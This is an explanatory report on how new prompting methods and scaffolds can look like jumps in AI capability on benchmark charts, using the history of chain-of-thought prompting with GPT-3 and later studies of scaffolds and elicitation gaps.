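# New Prompting Methods as a Confound in Measuring Jumps in AI Capability

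## How can a new prompt look like a jump in AI capability?

A large language model generates text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. Researchers measure these models' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and track progress by plotting the scores of successive models over time. Forecasters care about how abruptly the scores rise as well as how high they get. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology because advanced AI that arrives abruptly is arguably more likely to surprise people, shift power and be dangerous.

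A score always measures a model together with the text and software used to get answers from it. People keep finding better ways to get those answers, often after the model's training has ended. When a new model and a new method appear at about the same time, the method is a *confound*, a second cause that changes along with the one being studied, so people credit the method's effect to the model.

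### One model, two scores

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, a list of 50 names and asked for the 25th. The model answered correctly 21.33% of the time. When they repeated the full prompt, list and question together, the same model answered correctly 97.33% of the time.

The trick works because most language models process text in one direction, so the processing of each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. With one copy of the prompt, the model processes all 50 names before it reaches the question, whereas with two copies it processes the second list after the question. Length alone does not explain the gain, since padding the input with full stops to the same length did not help. The researchers designed the name task to highlight the effect, and gains were smaller on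 multiple-choice tests that put the question first. Still, across 70 combinations of model and test, repetition did significantly better 47 times and never significantly worse. When the researchers told the models to think step by step first, the advantage mostly disappeared (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties).

Suppose a company had launched a new model that spring and tested it on the name task with the doubled prompt, while the chart still showed single-prompt scores for every older model. The chart could have shown a jump from about 21% to about 97%, and most readers would have attributed it to the new model.

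Flash-Lite itself did not change between its two scores. A model's *weights* are the very large set of numbers that determines how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same until someone trains the model further. A *prompt*, the text that a user or tester gives the model, changes the output but not the weights.

*Few-shot prompting* means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with and without solved examples on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With the same weights, GPT-3 scored 64.3% when given only an instruction, 68.0% with one solved example, and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit. *Chain-of-thought prompting* gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, either by showing it worked solutions or by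 telling it to think step by step.

A *scaffold*, also called a harness, is software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) groups scaffolds with other techniques that improve a system after training "without changing the underlying model". In ReAct, a common simple scaffold, the model alternates between planning a step and carrying it out with a tool such as a web browser. More elaborate scaffolds have the model switch between roles, such as a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews the actor's progress. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the score of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points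 when they were included.

All of this is called *elicitation*, which means any effort to get a trained model to show what it can do, whether by prompt, scaffold or light fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training). The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also lists generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. Fine-tuning is a borderline case because it changes the model's weights. Developers do far more of it in *post-training*, the stage after the main training run in which they teach a model to follow instructions, among other things. A full round of post-training is better thought of as making a new model than as elicitation.

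A benchmark score is therefore a function S(model, method), where "method" means the prompt, the scaffold and every setting the tester chose. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, likewise treats even the simplest use of a language model as a system made of the model and an "elicitation protocol".

Every benchmark score depends on a prompting method, even when nobody has given the method much thought. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares how four popular evaluation programs run GPQA-Diamond, a simple multiple-choice test of 198 questions. All four word the instruction differently, only two tell the model to think step by step, and their default settings for randomness in the output range from none to a good deal. These differences probably matter little in this case. When Epoch AI ran one of OpenAI's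 open models under various prompts and settings, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for so short a test. But a reader can't know that in advance. As Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag*, a claim about what a model can do that doesn't say how the testers elicited it is therefore really a claim about one testing configuration.

A model's *latent capability* is the highest S(model, method) that any elicitation method could reach within a stated budget. The *elicitation gap* is the latent capability minus the measured score. For Flash-Lite on the name task with a single prompt, the gap was at least 76 percentage points. An *elicitation overhang* is an elicitation gap across existing models that a later method could close without new training.

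A definition of latent capability has to include a budget for improving the model's performance, because the same weights have a different latent capability under a different budget. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there will always be some further way to improve performance on a task, so there is no clear place to stop. It sets the budget at whatever a motivated bad actor would be likely to spend.

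### Three dates for one score

A score depends on both a model and a method, so it has three dates: when developers finished training the model, when someone found the method, and when someone first tried the two together and recorded the result.

Researchers can test a new prompting method on a model long after the model's release, and publish the results later still. Leviathan and colleagues tested seven models in February and March 2025 and published their paper that December. One of the seven was Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. The method is harder to date, because researchers can try related versions for some time before anyone tests the form that works. Leviathan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating only the question part of the input gained nothing, and another in which telling a model to re-read the question improved its reasoning.

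*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper that compares elicitation techniques, reports that researchers have in numerous cases drawn hidden capabilities out of models, "sometimes long after initial release". GPT-3 is the best-known example. People had been using it for some time before they learned how much better it performed when it wrote out its reasoning steps.

A chart of AI progress plots each result against a single date, which readers can easily mistake for another. One of the most widely cited charts comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. They plotted each horizon against the date the developer first publicly announced the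 model, which roughly dates the model. But they tested agents, which they define as a model plus a scaffold, and the axis doesn't show the scaffold's date.

METR chooses that scaffold when it runs the test. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it measures new models, staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, pick a suitable scaffold from several, and fix spurious failures before running the real test. The process takes at least one or two weeks, and publication can come much later. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did lighter elicitation for the others. So two neighbouring points on the chart may differ in both model and method, though the axis shows only the model. The rise in horizons since 2019, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, is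 so large that scaffold improvements are unlikely to explain much of it, but a good scaffold could plausibly produce a single high point.

A chart of record scores plots each score at the date when somebody achieved it by testing a model and a prompting method together. People then read the steps in the chart as moments when the models got better. If a team put a two-year-old model in a new scaffold and topped a leaderboard, the chart would date the record to the new scaffold.

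Published papers often don't report when or how a model was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor audited thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4% of those available in full text state when the tests took place. Many recent systems are *reasoning models*, which their developers have trained to produce long chains of thought before answering. Testers can often switch this behaviour off, but only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models disclose whether it was on.

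### How AI Impacts measures a jump

Whether a chart shows a jump depends on how much progress one would otherwise have expected. AI Impacts defines a *discontinuity* as progress far above the previous trend, and measures it by how many years earlier a level was reached than it would have been at the old rate of progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps.

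The researcher needs at least two earlier points, or there is no trend to compare with. They judge whether the past looks linear or exponential, and take the average rate between the first and last points of the relevant stretch. They then work out how many years of progress at that rate the new point represents, and subtract the years that really passed. In AI Impacts' example, the last data point stood at 600 units five years ago, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new development reaches 800:

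(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years

That is a 95-year discontinuity. Because of the final subtraction, a hundred years without progress followed by a sudden gain of a hundred years' expected progress counts as no discontinuity.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large. In many such cases, the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to predict what would come next. So a researcher also judges whether each case clearly departs from a well-established trend, and only those that do count as *robust*. In 38 historical trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, of which 20 were robust and 14 were both robust and large. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures are weak evidence about technology in general. It found no discontinuity of ten years or more in its two AI cases, which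 were chess ratings between 1984 and 2018 and AlexNet, the neural network famous for its 2012 success at labelling images. The image data, however, covered only two earlier years.

The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the curve assumed for earlier progress. *Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) estimates that the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was 416 years ahead of its time if ship tonnage had been growing exponentially. If tonnage had been growing along a hyperbola, which fits the naval data rather well, the ship was 11 years ahead.

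A jump also differs from a lasting change of pace. A *trend break* is a date when the level or slope of a series changes, and it may involve no single large step. Sometimes the two occur together. Around the discovery of a new superconducting material in 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity jumped, and its growth rate rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

Another rule in AI Impacts' method matters more for language models than the group probably intended. Because historical data are patchy, the group records the best performance it knows of at each date rather than the best that might have been possible. If a record in 1909 was somewhere between 10 and 12, the group enters 10. If some progress is known only to have happened between 2010 and 2015, the group enters it in 2015.

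This is sensible for ships and does little harm, because tonnage is calculated from a hull's length and width, which shipwrights settle in the yard. They can still change those dimensions by rebuilding the ship, as they did in January 1852 when they cut the unfinished warship *Duke of Wellington* apart in two places and lengthened it by 30 feet. The nearest equivalent for a model is more training. When the *Great Eastern* appeared, it was six times the size of the three-year-old *Persia*, until then the largest ship in the world, and no new way of loading the *Persia* has since closed that gap.

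People do discover better ways to prompt existing language models. The record on a benchmark at a given date is the highest S(model, method), the score a model gets with a given method, among all the pairs tried by then. A better model can raise the record, and so can a better method applied to an existing model, and the step on the chart looks the same either way. Under this best-known rule, an ability that a model has had since the end of its training appears on the chart only when someone finds out how to use it.

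### A toy chart

Suppose a developer releases one model a year for three years. With the usual prompt, the models score 20, 22 and 24 on a benchmark. In year three, somebody finds a better prompting method that adds 30 points to the score of any of the three models.

| | Year 1 model | Year 2 model | Year 3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the old method | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Score with the new method, found in year 3 | 50 | 52 | 54 |
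| Charted by method date (best known at the time) | 20 | 22 | 54 |
| Charted by model date (best known now) | 50 | 52 | 54 |

If we chart the results by method date, the record scores are 20, 22 and 54. The last step of 32 points took one year, but would have taken sixteen at the earlier rate of 2 points a year. By AI Impacts' arithmetic, that is a 15-year discontinuity, although an estimate based on only two earlier points is not very robust. If we instead give every model the new method and chart the results by model date, the same three models score 50, 52 and 54, and there is no discontinuity.

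In a longer series, the jump may move instead of vanishing. For example, the series could also include two older models, from the two years before year one, that scored 16 and 18. The new method does not help these models at all, perhaps because they are too weak to use it. By method date, the 15-year jump stays in year three. By model date, the series is 16, 18, 50, 52, 54, and a jump of the same size appears in year one. An analyst looking for its cause would ask what the developer changed in training just before the year-one model. Nobody could have seen the jump at the time, because the method that exposes it did not yet exist.

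The record chart also leaves out evidence that it is misleading. Suppose a researcher in year four tests the year-one model with the new method, and it scores 50. That is the most informative result in this example, but it never appears on the chart because the record is already 54.

Which chart to use depends on the question. The method-date chart is accurate for a firm deciding in year two which tasks to hand over to AI, because the firm could get a score of at most 22 at that time. Someone who wants to know whether training suddenly became more productive in year three needs the model-date chart, which shows that it didn't.

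The model-date chart is harder to draw and is never finished, because each new method may raise the points for old models again. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states that some further improvement is always available. The chart also requires access to old models. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 when Kwa and colleagues ran their tests, so they tested a successor that the company advertised as equivalent and plotted the result at GPT-3's release date.

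The toy example generously assumes that the new method helps all three models equally. Suppose instead that it adds 10 points to the first model's score, 20 to the second's and 30 to the third's. The scores, charted by model date, would then be 30, 42 and 54. The line would still have no discontinuity, but it would climb six times as steeply as it did under the old method.

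## How long did step-by-step prompting go unnoticed in GPT-3?

Hobbyists were prompting GPT-3 to work step by step within about seven weeks of its publication in 2020. People often say, wrongly, that the ability sat unused until 2022, when researchers discovered that the model could solve mathematical word problems if they told it to think step by step. The most-quoted scores also come from a later model that OpenAI had trained further, not the one published in 2020.

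### From a game to a benchmark

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. They had tested it on arithmetic as well as trivia, and it did badly at problems such as multiplication. By June, selected outsiders could use GPT-3 through an API, which let programmers send text to the model and receive its output. Other people used it through the "Dragon" mode of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types an action and the model writes what happens next.

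In July, some of these users found a way around the weak arithmetic. *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, recounts that they set up a fictional dialogue between the player and a character, in which the character worked through the problem one step at a time. GPT-3 could then solve problems it got wrong when users asked for the answer outright.

Gwern also keeps a directory of links on the subject, *‘inner monologue (AI)’*. Its earliest GPT-3 entries are three anonymous items from the message board 4chan. In one, players got worked steps by talking to Holo the Wise Wolf, a character from a Japanese fantasy series. In another, someone got a character from a romance game to do arithmetic. The next entries are two tweets from 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid. One reports that teaching GPT-3 to try answers in a loop and check each of them "also seems to work".

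A post on the forum LessWrong that summer shows more of what this took. The author wanted GPT-3 to add a list of numbers by recursion, that is, by repeatedly taking the first number off the list and adding it to a running total. The author first got GPT-3 to describe the steps, then used one session of the game to pick out the first number and another to keep the total. This worked, though the author had to retry twice when the model gave no usable answer. The author reported that the right prompts were hard to find and that they had almost given up several times. A reader who tried a similar question in the game got a muddled reply and asked whether there was a tutorial.

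Gwern tentatively explains why GPT-3 did not write out its steps unprompted. The model can keep an intermediate result only in the text it has already produced. But people seldom show all their working in the kind of text that GPT-3 learned to imitate, so it tends to go straight to an answer, which is often wrong. Errors also compound over multiple steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets all five steps of a problem right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%. A method that makes each step somewhat more reliable can therefore greatly raise the final score.

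Researchers kept rediscovering step-by-step prompting, including the volunteer research group EleutherAI and, later, several academic groups. In early 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" and demonstrated it on a simple arithmetic problem, but they did not test it on a benchmark. Later that year, Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate calculations on what they called a scratchpad.

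Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the name "chain-of-thought prompting" in January 2022, in the first version of a Google paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight example problems with worked solutions and put them before each test question. They used the same eight on four of their five sets of mathematical word problems, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. According to the paper's revised version, worked examples more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. The score of PaLM, Google's own model, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task and paired with a second model that checked its solutions.

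The gain held when different people wrote the steps. Two co-authors independently wrote their own steps for the same examples, and with another Google model, LaMDA, every version beat examples without steps by a wide margin.

### One problem, four prompts

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples were optional. They illustrated this with a problem about a juggler who has 16 balls. Half of the balls are golf balls, half of the golf balls are blue, and the model has to work out how many blue golf balls there are.

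| Method | What the prompt contained besides the problem | GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The opening words of an answer, "The answer (arabic numerals) is" | 8 (wrong) |
| Few-shot prompting | A solved problem about tennis balls, giving only the answer, 11 | 8 (wrong) |
| Chain-of-thought prompting with a worked example | The same tennis problem, with the steps that lead to 11 | 4 (right) |
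| Chain-of-thought prompting without examples | "Let's think step by step" | 4 (right) |

The wrong answer, 8, comes from halving 16 only once. With either of the last two prompts, the model wrote that there were 8 golf balls and then halved that number.

The method without examples takes two rounds. In the first, the tester adds "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model writes out its reasoning. In the second, the tester sends back the question and the reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes the sentence. The second round separates the final answer from the reasoning, which may contain several other numbers, so that a program can score it.

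Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests on text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3. The five added words raised its score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems that need more than one step, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. With eight worked examples, the model did better still, reaching 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. The five words also raised PaLM's scores, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K, so the effect was not limited to OpenAI's models.

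The researchers also tried 16 different phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" scored highest, and "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as no phrase at all. Reynolds and McDonell's wording from 2021 scored 72.2%. Their prompt was therefore nearly as good as "Let's think step by step", at least on this later model, but their paper hadn't measured its effect.

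Some of the other results show that a badly worded baseline can exaggerate the gain from step-by-step prompting. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing should score around 50%, the step-by-step prompt appeared to raise text-davinci-002's score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But most of that gain came from the baseline's wording. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the final answer with the words "The answer is", and left out "(Yes or No)", the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning and 52.3% with step-by-step prompting. Wording had much less effect on MultiArith, where changing the answer phrase raised the baseline only from 17.7% to 22.7%.

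### How much of this could the 2020 model do?

The rise from 17.7% to 78.7% was measured on text-davinci-002, not the 2020 model, though people often cite it as proof of what GPT-3 could already do in 2020. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 further to follow instructions, using data that ran to June 2021. By then, GPT-3 enthusiasts had been discussing step-by-step prompts online for almost a year, and some of that text may have been in the training data. Kojima and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had released little detail about the data, but point out that the published descriptions give no sign of special training for multi-step reasoning.

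Fortunately, they also tested the original GPT-3, which OpenAI still offered in the spring of 2022 under the name davinci. An appendix to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* gives its MultiArith scores alongside those of two further-trained descendants:

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 (davinci) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
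| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight worked examples | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

A weaker version of the popular story is still true. The 2020 model solved 44.3% of the problems with worked examples and 3.3% when asked directly, so its elicitation gap on this test was at least 41 percentage points. Some of that gap comes from having examples at all. In the fairest comparison, between eight examples with steps and eight without, the steps alone added 36 points. Anyone with access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 could have typed in those examples.

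However, "Let's think step by step" helped the original model much less, raising the share of problems it solved to only 19.0%. A tester who had thought of the prompt in June 2020 might have tried it on five or ten problems, seen mostly wrong answers, and moved on. The smaller versions of the original GPT-3 gained nothing from the prompt.

Suppose a chart had shown the original GPT-3 with a direct question, at 3.3%, and then text-davinci-002 with the step-by-step prompt, at 78.7%. The rise is 75.4 points. How much of it is due to the prompt depends on which change we make first:

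- If we change the prompt and then the model, the prompt contributes 15.7 points and the model 59.7.
- If we change the model and then the prompt, the model contributes 14.4 points and the prompt 61.0.

Each change made alone is worth about 15 points. The other 45 appear only when we make both. So "the model could do it all along" and "the later training did it" are both wrong as accounts of the 78.7%. One plausible reason is that OpenAI trained the later models to follow instructions, and "Let's think step by step" works like an instruction, whereas worked examples give even an untrained imitator a pattern to continue. (Whether the written steps reveal an ability or supply part of it is a separate matter.)

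The middle column makes the choice of method look even more important. Text-davinci-001 scored much higher than the original GPT-3 with the step-by-step prompt (47.8% against 19.0%) but lower with worked examples (36.8% against 44.3%).

The same mix-up affects a comparison between the new prompt and fine-tuning. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 40.7% with the five added words, while an earlier GPT-3 model scored 33% after researchers fine-tuned it for the task. The two scores come from different models as well as different methods, so they don't show that the prompt works better than fine-tuning.

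### Which date counts as the discovery?

The measured lag runs from weeks to years, depending on which event one takes as the discovery.

| Event | Date | Time since GPT-3's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Players and API users get worked steps from GPT-3 | By 17 July 2020 | About 7 weeks |
| Researchers publish a step-by-step prompt, without benchmark scores | February 2021 | About 9 months |
| Researchers publish benchmark scores with worked examples | January 2022 | 20 months |
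| Researchers publish benchmark scores with "Let's think step by step" | May 2022 | 2 years |
| Developers routinely train models on step-by-step text | 2023 | About 3 years |

The earliest date comes from Reisner's *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'* (The Atlantic, April 2026), which argues that AI companies advertising reasoning are just copying a trick that gamers on 4chan invented in 2020. The surviving threads support the gamers' claim to have found the trick early, but the companies have done more than copy it. Even with the trick, the original GPT-3 could solve only some easy word problems, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

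It is also unclear whether the people on these dates discovered the same thing. The players of July 2020 guided GPT-3 through individual problems, often correcting it or asking again, which makes it hard to tell how much of the work they did themselves. Wei and colleagues had a fixed set of examples that worked on hundreds of unseen problems without human intervention. Kojima and colleagues removed the need for examples. Arguably, the players discovered that GPT-3 could work in steps, and the academics later discovered how reliably it could do so.

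July 2020 is the right date for judging how hard the ability was to find. Amateurs found it in their spare time, with no special tools, soon after they got access to GPT-3. The idea wasn't new, since Ling and colleagues had trained a model in 2017 to write out the steps of algebra problems. July 2020 is also the right date for a security analyst, because from then on anyone who read the right forum could have used the trick.

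An analyst explaining a jump on a benchmark chart needs the 2022 dates, because an anecdote on a message board doesn't provide a benchmark score. Businesses that bought software built on GPT-3 and never wrote their own prompts saw little change until developers adopted step-by-step prompting.

The popular figure of two years is therefore defensible only as the time until somebody published a score for that particular sentence. Somebody already knew about step-by-step prompting after about a fifteenth of that time.

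The gap between the first two dates and the later ones also reflects how the information travelled. Enthusiasts discussed the trick widely among themselves, but in threads, tweets and game transcripts. Researchers, meanwhile, were used to testing GPT-3 by first showing it a few questions with answers but no working, as Brown and colleagues had done. The habit of giving examples was so strong that even Wei and colleagues published no scores without them, according to Kojima and colleagues. Their paper therefore left open how the models would do with only an instruction.

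### Can tests at release set an upper limit?

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), the AI researcher Samuel Bowman generalized from cases like this that testing a model when it is released cannot put an upper limit on its abilities. Passing a test shows that the model can do the task with at least one method, but failing shows only that the method used did not work, and testers cannot try methods that have not been invented yet. *NN Inner Monologue* makes the same point: "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

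A tester who asked GPT-3 the MultiArith questions directly in 2020 would have seen a score of 3.3% and might have reported that the model could not do multi-step arithmetic. Adding eight examples in the standard format at the time would have raised the score only to 8.1%. Both results would have been accurate but far below what the same weights could do.

But one large case does not show that such finds are common. The GPT-3 story is retold because the gain was so large, while prompts that did nothing are forgotten. Even this prompt helped little on many tasks. On SingleEq, a set of easier arithmetic problems, Kojima and colleagues found a gain of about 3 points with one way of asking for the answer and none with the other. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the prompt lowered text-davinci-002's score from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model's reasoning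 sometimes ended with several answers instead of one.

GPT-3 was also unusually easy to underestimate, because hardly anyone had experience prompting a model of that size and the missing method was simple. A tester today would try step-by-step reasoning at the start, and reasoning models do it without being prompted to. Testers would therefore no longer miss this method, but they don't know how many others they still miss.

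Bowman's argument and the reply to it are compatible. Bowman's argument is about what a failed test can rule out, and it is hard to fault on that point. The reply is about how likely a large late gain is, which is mostly what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release a model. Estimating that likelihood would require data on how much many different models gained from methods that people found after release, including all the cases with no gain. GPT-3 is only one case, and people chose it because it was extreme.

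The seven-week lag gives some grounds for optimism about testing. If OpenAI had given a few hundred gamers access to GPT-3 before announcing it, then tested their best prompting tricks on a benchmark, it might well have found much of the 41-point gap. Gamers had found step-by-step prompting by mid-July 2020, but the benchmark scores took another year and a half.

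## How much can the method change a score when the model stays the same?

Researchers have tested many methods besides step-by-step prompting while keeping the model the same. On realistic benchmarks, the effects ranged from no detectable change to a gain of nearly 48 percentage points. Most of the largest gains come from comparisons with a weak starting method or from systems that use far more computing power on each question.

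### Converting points into training compute

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing methods, because ten points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute (the total calculation used to train a model) to improve the score as much as the method does. If a model with a new prompt scores as well as one trained with five times the compute and prompted the old way, the new prompt's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

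One of their conversions concerns a system for solving maths problems. A language model writes many solutions to each problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picks one to submit. Researchers had trained some verifiers on whether the final answer was right and others on human checks of every step. The step-checked verifiers raised the score by about 8 points. To express that in compute, Davidson and colleagues needed to know what extra training buys on the same test. With the answer-checked verifiers, a model trained with roughly 200 times more compute scored 72% instead of 52%. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, a 200-fold increase buys 20 points, and 8 points would take an increase of

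200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times

The result is very sensitive to the 20 in that formula. If 200 times the compute had raised the score by 40 points, the same 8-point gain would be equivalent to about 3 times the compute. If it had raised the score by only 5 points, the gain would be equivalent to about 4,800 times the compute. A huge compute-equivalent gain can therefore reflect how little extra training helps on that test, more than how good the method is.

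When there was too little data to fit a curve, Davidson and colleagues looked for a small model that, with the method, beat a larger model without it. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights did better with solved examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting) than the version with 175 billion weights did without them. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took 175 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 26 times as much compute to train. Few-shot prompting therefore improved performance on SuperGLUE more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. On two other tests, it was equivalent to only about a 2-fold increase.

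The survey covers five kinds of method. One example of each shows the range:

| Kind of method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates; none on translation | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many benchmarks | About 10 times |
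| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through a tree of possible actions | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks the best of 100 attempts | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | About 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, more than 67 on maths | Unchanged |

Most of the methods raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. These figures are dated because they describe models from 2020 to 2023, and developers have since built several of the methods into training. The last kind of method in the table is also closer to post-training than to elicitation, because it changes what the model has learned.

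Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from papers whose authors had chosen the benchmarks and had an incentive to choose ones that favored their method. When a paper allowed several comparisons on a benchmark, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the one with the highest gain. They also point out that the unit doesn't work for many agents. A model without tools can't browse the web however much compute goes into training it, so no increase in training compute would match the gain from adding tools.

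Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting depended heavily on the models and tests they used. Their figure of more than 9 came from Google's PaLM models. Google had trained the largest of these on too little text for its size, so moving up to it improved scores less than it should have, which made the prompt look better by comparison. When they repeated the comparison with newer models, they got factors between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The newer tests also involved less mathematics, where step-by-step prompting helps most.

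### GPT-4 before and after post-training

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. In 2024, METR built a series of agents on different versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave them 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering hard questions using a browser. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. Scores had levelled off by that limit, so a higher one would probably not have raised them.

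| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | Simple | 5% |
| June 2023 release, after OpenAI's post-training | Simple | 30% |
| June 2023 release | METR's best | 38% |

The simple scaffold let the model run commands and Python code. METR's best scaffold added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. With this scaffold, the model also proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

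That work raised the score by 8 points, which was not statistically significant because each of the last two scores had a margin of error of plus or minus 6 points. OpenAI's post-training had raised the score by about 26 points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. Post-training produces a new model, so only the 8-point gain measures the effect of a better method on the same model.

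METR explains why its figures could be too high or too low. It spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so the 5% is probably too low. It also favoured tasks on which it expected these particular agents to perform differently, which may have inflated the differences. On the other hand, it had limited access to GPT-4's weights and left out several obvious techniques. It also never ran the base model in its best scaffold, so the experiment can't show how much that scaffold would have helped a model without post-training. With GPT-3, the effect of a prompt depended heavily on which version of the model received it.

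METR also tried the same GPT-4 with two scaffolds built by others, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold. Apparently, a poor scaffold could lower the score more easily than an elaborate one could raise it.

### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Research from 2026 seems to support opposite answers. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results that records accuracy and cost. It typically runs a model on each benchmark with both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for that benchmark. The benchmark and the price of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than adding the identity of the model. In the most extreme cases, switching to a specialised scaffold gave the same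 accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, reports that the scaffold had almost no effect. Across 642 tasks, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the choice of task.

These percentages measure different things. The programming figures describe single attempts, where task difficulty matters so much that even the choice of model accounts for only a tiny share of the variation in results. Gundlach and colleagues used average scores and held price constant. Stronger models usually cost more, so holding price constant also removes part of the difference between models.

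Any such share also depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers test. Both shares will be small if the models are similar and the scaffolds are equally good, but the scaffold's share will be large if one scaffold barely works. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used data that included the same leaderboard to estimate how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, their estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, so a single figure for the importance of scaffolds is unlikely to hold across benchmarks.

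### Weak baselines and strong ones

The gain from a scaffold depends on which scaffold it replaces. The general-purpose scaffold on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists some of the resulting gaps between it and SWE-agent, a scaffold for software work, on 50 software-repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

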